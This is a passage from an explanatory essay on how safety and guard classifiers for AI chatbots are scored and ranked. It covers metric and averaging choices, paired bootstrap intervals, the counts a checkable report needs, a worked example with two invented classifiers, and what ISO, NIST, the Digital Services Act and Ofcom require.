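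Evidence from medical imaging is more directly relevant. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed competitions from 2015 in which algorithms outlined organs or other structures in images. One common metric is the largest distance between the algorithm's outline and the correct one. In one task, switching to a variant that ignores the largest 5% of distances moved the last of ten algorithms to first place. In some tasks, changing the method of combining results across images changed almost every team's rank.

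Their study also shows that the handling of missing results can determine a ranking. If organizers ignored missing results, a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms could have come first by submitting only their most plausible outlines. Vendors could exploit a guard leaderboard that drops unreadable answers in a similar way.

### Separating choices from chance

All these reversals come from scoring the same results in different ways. Sampling error is a separate problem, because a different set of test items might have put another classifier first under the same rule. A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't settle which rule to use. In the forecasting study, the company's method ranked 23rd in 1,992 of 2,000 random redraws of the customers. Its rank for individual customers is therefore very certain, but it could still rank differently on the market total.

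A paired bootstrap estimates the sampling error in the difference between two classifiers:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. If the groups are fixed, draw separately within each.
2. Score both classifiers on this same draw, using the chosen metric and average.
3. Record the difference, and repeat a few thousand times.
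4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If it excludes zero, chance in the selection of items is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

Using the same draw of items for both classifiers matters because classifiers tend to get the same items wrong. Suppose A labels 870 of 1,000 items correctly and B labels 850. On 30 items only A is right, and on 10 only B is. A leads by 2 points, with a standard error of √(40 − 20² / 1,000) / 1,000, or 0.63 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 1.55 points and widen the interval to between −1.0 and 5.0. Readers who only check whether two published intervals overlap can therefore dismiss a real difference.

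The calculation requires every classifier's label on every item. Hu publishes these labels and reports bootstrap intervals for individual models from 2,000 redraws. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides software for studying uncertainty in competition rankings.

Rankings from small tests often fail this kind of check. When Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled the test images, first place was stable in only 21% of tasks under the most common metric, an overlap score equivalent to F1 on pixels. The typical task in their survey had 20 test cases.

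Redrawing single items understates the uncertainty if some of them are closely related, such as five translations of one prompt or ten jailbreaks built on the same request. In that case, the evaluator should redraw each family of related items as a group. Even then, the interval reflects only chance in the selection of items and doesn't account for wrong labels or a test set that differs from real traffic.

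In a large test, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Gringras guarded against this by deciding in advance to treat a change of less than two percentage points in measured safety as negligible. Two kinds of surrounding software each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points overall, a statistically significant change but within that margin. A similar margin would make dominance more practical for small groups. An evaluator could require A to be clearly better somewhere and no more than, say, two points worse on either error rate in any group, with intervals narrow enough to support both claims.

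An evaluator can also combine the two checks by recomputing every cell of a multiverse table in each redraw. In the example with Hu's models, Qwen 32B beats Gemma 0.48 to 0.49 when models are ranked by their worst benchmark and k is 1. That gap is about one item in 100, so many redraws would probably reverse it. Qwen's lead in the mean over all seven benchmarks, 0.27 to 0.35, is much less likely to be due to chance.

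## What a report must contain for a safety claim to be checked

Readers need the counts for every group to build a multiverse table, and every classifier's label on every item to run a paired bootstrap. Few published comparisons of safety classifiers provide both. The comparison of 14 guard models, for example, reports recall and precision, from which readers must work out the false alarms, and its category counts probably mix safe and unsafe items.

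### What a reader needs to redo a ranking

Above all, a checkable report needs four counts for each classifier in each group: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Readers can use them to compute any metric that depends only on true and predicted labels. Rates alone are not enough, because a recall of 70% could mean 7 of 10 items or 700 of 1,000. The counts also give the test set's prevalence, but the evaluator has to estimate the prevalence in real traffic or leave that to the buyer.

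A reader needs the definition of each group, its weight and the averaging formula to calculate a headline score from the counts. The term "macro F1" doesn't specify any of these.

A report must give the threshold's value, the rule used to choose it and the data it was chosen on. Goehausen and Sousa are more careful about this than most. They chose the single threshold that gave the highest F1 with false alarms held to 1%. But in one passage they describe searching for it on the same predictions they later score, and in another they describe using separate validation data. The choice of data probably makes only a tiny difference with one threshold and 12,111 items, but it might matter more with 200 items.

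A report must also state the rules used to produce its answer key. Hu lists how each benchmark's labels became "flag" or "do not flag". For ToxiGen, where people rated each item's toxicity from 1 to 5, Hu dropped every item with a score of 3. This is reasonable, but it presumably makes the test easier for all the models. Hu also had two newer language models relabel 150 items from the other six benchmarks, and their agreement with the key was high (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87).

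A report must count failed outputs and labels other than "safe" or "unsafe" separately, and split each count by whether the item is truly safe or unsafe. For Hu's six general-purpose models, only 2 of 8,388 outputs were unreadable, so how they are scored can't affect the ranking. GuardReasoner's odd results on HarmBench showed that readers can't assume this elsewhere.

To support intervals on the differences between classifiers, a report can list, for each pair, the number of items that only one of the two labels correctly. Fourteen classifiers make 91 pairs, so releasing a file with one row per item and one column per classifier is simpler.

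Trivial baselines are easy to add. Goehausen and Sousa report that flagging everything would score an F1 of 84.4% on their data, only 13 points below their detector's pooled 97.4%. Readers can also use this baseline to calculate the prevalence of positives, p = 0.844 / (2 − 0.844) = 73%.

### The report filled in for two classifiers

Suppose an evaluator tests two invented classifiers, V and W, on 1,500 prompts and publishes these details:

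- **Headline score:** the mean of the F1 scores in three groups, with equal weights fixed before the test.
- **Answer key:** the majority vote of three annotators.
- **V's threshold:** 0.42, set on 2,000 separate everyday prompts so that V flags 5% of the harmless ones.
- **W's labels:** "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", with "unsure" counted as unsafe.
- **Unreadable answers:** counted as not flagged.

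| | Everyday | Jailbreaks | Self-harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe / safe prompts | 100 / 900 | 300 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 450 / 1,050 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| V: TP / FN / FP / TN | 80 / 20 / 45 / 855 | 270 / 30 / 20 / 80 | 35 / 15 / 5 / 45 | 385 / 65 / 70 / 980 |
| W: TP / FN / FP / TN | 85 / 15 / 90 / 810 | 255 / 45 / 15 / 85 | 45 / 5 / 10 / 40 | 385 / 65 / 115 / 935 |
| V: unreadable answers, unsafe / safe | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
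| W: "unsure", unsafe / safe | 10 / 60 | 20 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 35 / 70 |
| Unsafe prompts: only V right / only W right | 5 / 10 | 25 / 10 | 2 / 12 | 32 / 32 |
| Safe prompts: only V right / only W right | 60 / 15 | 5 / 10 | 7 / 2 | 72 / 27 |
| F1: V / W | 0.711 / 0.618 | 0.915 / 0.895 | 0.778 / 0.857 | mean 0.801 / 0.790 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.182 | 0.857 | 0.667 | mean 0.569 |

V leads by 0.011 on the headline score. The counts imply a standard error of about 0.02 for that difference (a linear approximation), so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.05, and the lead could easily be due to chance. The lead also depends on how "unsure" is counted. If it were counted as safe, W's three F1 scores would be 0.732, 0.862 and 0.842, and its mean of 0.812 would put it ahead.

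Pooling gives V a larger lead, with an F1 of 0.851 (770 / 905) against 0.811 (770 / 950) for W. Both classifiers catch 385 of the 450 unsafe prompts, and V raises 45 fewer false alarms. But V misses 15 of the 50 unsafe self-harm prompts, while W misses 5. This 20-point gap in recall has a standard error of √(14 − 10² / 50) / 50, or 6.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 34 points. Dropping V's six unreadable answers would raise its self-harm recall from 70% to 80% (35 / 44) and make the gap look much smaller.

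V raises fewer false alarms on everyday prompts, but W catches more self-harm prompts, so the claim "V is better than W" doesn't hold as it stands.

### What the standards require

The most relevant formal standard is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 specification for measuring classifiers of any kind. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). The standard recommends a list of things to report but does not require them, since it introduces the list with "should", which marks a recommendation in such documents, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement.

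That list includes the source, size and composition of the test data, how the evaluator established the correct labels, and the numbers of true and false positives "at representative operating points". If the composition includes the numbers of safe and unsafe items, a reader can also work out the true and false negatives, but only for the test as a whole. The specification doesn't include separate counts for each dataset, language or harm.

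On averaging, it is firmer. Evaluators who classify items into three or more classes shall report their reason for choosing a pooled, equal-weight or size-weighted average. An annex shows what is at stake with one set of 4,964 predictions in three classes:

| Average | F1, % |
|---|---|
| Equal weight per class | 63.90 |
| Pooled | 85.92 |
| Weighted by class size | 87.60 |

The smallest class has 223 items and an F1 of 19.82, which barely shows in the last two averages. But the rule covers only averages over classes, so a leaderboard that averages over datasets or languages, as Artificial Analysis and GuardBench do, could ignore it without violating its wording.

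The specification advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. For imbalanced data, it recommends the area under the precision-recall curve over AUROC, a general rule that McDermott and colleagues reject. It is less clear about thresholds. It forbids using the test set to adjust "hyperparameters", but it describes these as settings that affect how a model learns, so an evaluator could argue that a threshold isn't one.

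The specification says evaluators should report significance tests, or say that they did none, and correct for multiple comparisons, which is better than most leaderboards' practice. If the 14 guard models were all equally good, testing the 91 pairs at the 5% level without correction would produce between four and five "significant" differences on average. The specification also calls trivial baselines useful, as long as they aren't the only comparison.

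ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* will replace the 2022 text and, as its title indicates, cover more than classification. ISO/IEC registered it as a draft international standard on May 29, 2026.

Medical imaging has a more detailed guide to metrics in Metrics Reloaded, a framework by an international group of experts. In *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier‐Hein (2025) blame poor validation for much of the gap between new medical AI methods and their use in clinics. Metrics Reloaded mainly addresses the choice of metric, which it bases on a description of the problem, including how rare the classes are and which confusions are worse. Its companion, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, argues that the pitfalls it collects also apply in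 other fields. Neither can determine how much weight a chatbot company should give self-harm relative to fraud.

AI 800-2, one of two relevant documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. It is voluntary, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as a first draft, open for comment until March 31. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and supports the draft's practice of qualifying claims.

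Releasing item-level results would solve most of the problem. Readers could then choose any average, any metric based on labels, and any grouping that the items' labels allow. To try another threshold, they would also need the raw scores. A recommendation that evaluators "consider" releasing results is weak, because they can consider it and then not do it.

The Princeton researchers have further requirements, including repeated runs of each test. They ran each task five times and point out that two AI agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks from run to run. Repeated runs may matter less for classifiers. Hu ran 25 combinations of model and benchmark with three random seeds, and neither error rate had a standard deviation above 0.012. A report should still state the number of runs.

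NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the items in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar items. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. If V and W each label a given prompt the same way every time, V's headline lead on these 1,500 prompts would not change if the test were repeated. The interval from −0.03 to 0.05 estimates V's lead on the wider population of similar prompts, which is what a buyer cares about.

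AI 800-3 also tests a type of model that estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. This can give narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. The difficulty estimates could also be useful for safety tests, because a prompt that nearly every good classifier gets "wrong" may be mislabeled. AI 800-3 makes evaluators define what they are estimating, but they still have to decide how to weight the groups, which errors to count and where to put the threshold.

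In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guidance document for outside evaluators. The network is made up of government AI institutes and has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. Its guidance builds on AI 800-2 and still links to that document's first draft. The network asks evaluators to score every model's outputs by the same criteria. It also asks them to record each change they make while tuning a test, with the reason and the effect, which would expose a threshold or mode chosen after the fact. But the guidance excludes interpreting results and testing safeguards, so it gives little direct help to someone ranking guard models.

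### "Error rate" under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy and error figures for automated moderation by official EU language, which makes language a compulsory grouping. But the Act defines neither "accuracy" nor "rate of error". If V moderated posts and the everyday group were a sample of them, a platform could call any of these its error rate:

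| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe posts wrongly flagged | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| All posts wrongly labeled | 65 / 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Flags reversed on appeal, if ten users appeal and win | 10 / 125 | 8% |
| Unsafe posts missed | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Flags that are wrong | 45 / 125 | 36% |

The highest figure is seven times the lowest. The appeals figure is convenient because the platform already has the data, but it depends on how many users appeal, so a platform could lower it by making appeals harder. It also leaves out missed harm, since nobody appeals against a post staying up.

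The Commission's common templates put the figures in the same place in every report, but two platforms' figures are comparable only if both divide the same kind of error by the same kind of total. Max Davy's proposal to report precision and recall would standardize the totals, though a platform can estimate recall only by labeling a random sample of posts, including those its classifier didn't flag.

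Britain's approach is closer to a pass mark. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, a technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves after advice from Ofcom. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, Ofcom proposed assessing technologies through an audit and raised independent performance testing as a possible addition.

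Setting a pass mark avoids ranking classifiers, but it still involves choosing a metric, groups and a threshold. If the only requirement were a minimum recall, a classifier that flags everything would pass. An accredited classifier could also fail in use if a service ran it at a different threshold than the assessment did, so an accreditation would need to specify the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the threshold that produced them.

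### Objections to fuller reporting

Buyers want one number, and many will never open an appendix, so it makes sense to print a headline score. The report should also include the counts behind it, because even one skeptical reader can use them to recompute the ranking and warn the others. The table for V and W takes half a page and requires no extra testing. Even a single clause helps, and with one, readers of IBM's announcement could have learned what its 86% was a percentage of.

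A more serious worry is that vendors may train on published test items, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores meaningless. Publishing counts doesn't create this problem, because they reveal almost nothing about the text of the items. An evaluator can keep the prompts private and publish the counts, the labeling rules and a few sample prompts from each group. The International Network recommends private questions or answers for this reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that goes further by testing models on data NIST keeps sealed. The program doesn't cover safety classifiers yet, and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bordoloi, 2026).

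If the test items are secret, outsiders have to trust the evaluator's labels. They could question the labels in the comparison of 14 guard models because RealToxicityPrompts is public. If the evaluator released each set of secret items when a new one replaced it, outsiders could check the labels then. Secrecy also doesn't fully work for classifiers that run only on a vendor's servers, because the evaluator has to send the prompts there and the vendor could keep them.

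Vendors may also refuse to release outputs because they fear that competitors will copy their classifiers or publicize the failures. Anyone can test an open model and publish its labels without the vendor's consent. For a closed model, the vendor could release counts by group, which give competitors very little to copy. When a vendor withholds even those counts, rivals and buyers have to guess. Goehausen and Sousa compare their detector with one from the security company Lakera at equal false alarm rates, but Lakera published no false alarm rate for three parts of one benchmark, so they assumed 1% and marked those rows. They also lacked Lakera's labels on individual items, so they could only check whether its published score fell inside the interval for their own score, which leaves out the uncertainty in Lakera's. A leaderboard could list such a product separately as "not comparable", which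 would give its vendor a reason to publish more.

Fixing the aggregation rule in advance stops evaluators from picking weights that favor a preferred model, but it also tells vendors what to aim for. This can be good. If self-harm has a third of the weight because of its importance, a vendor that works on self-harm is doing what the evaluator wants. It is harmful when vendors exploit quirks of the formula, such as F1's tendency to reward extra flagging, because they can raise their scores without improving their classifiers. Published counts make this visible by showing the extra false alarms.

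An evaluator who still worries that vendors will tune their classifiers to the scoring weights could give the weights to a third party before the test and reveal them after submissions close. Vendors would then have no formula to exploit, but they would also know less about which harms the evaluator considers most important.
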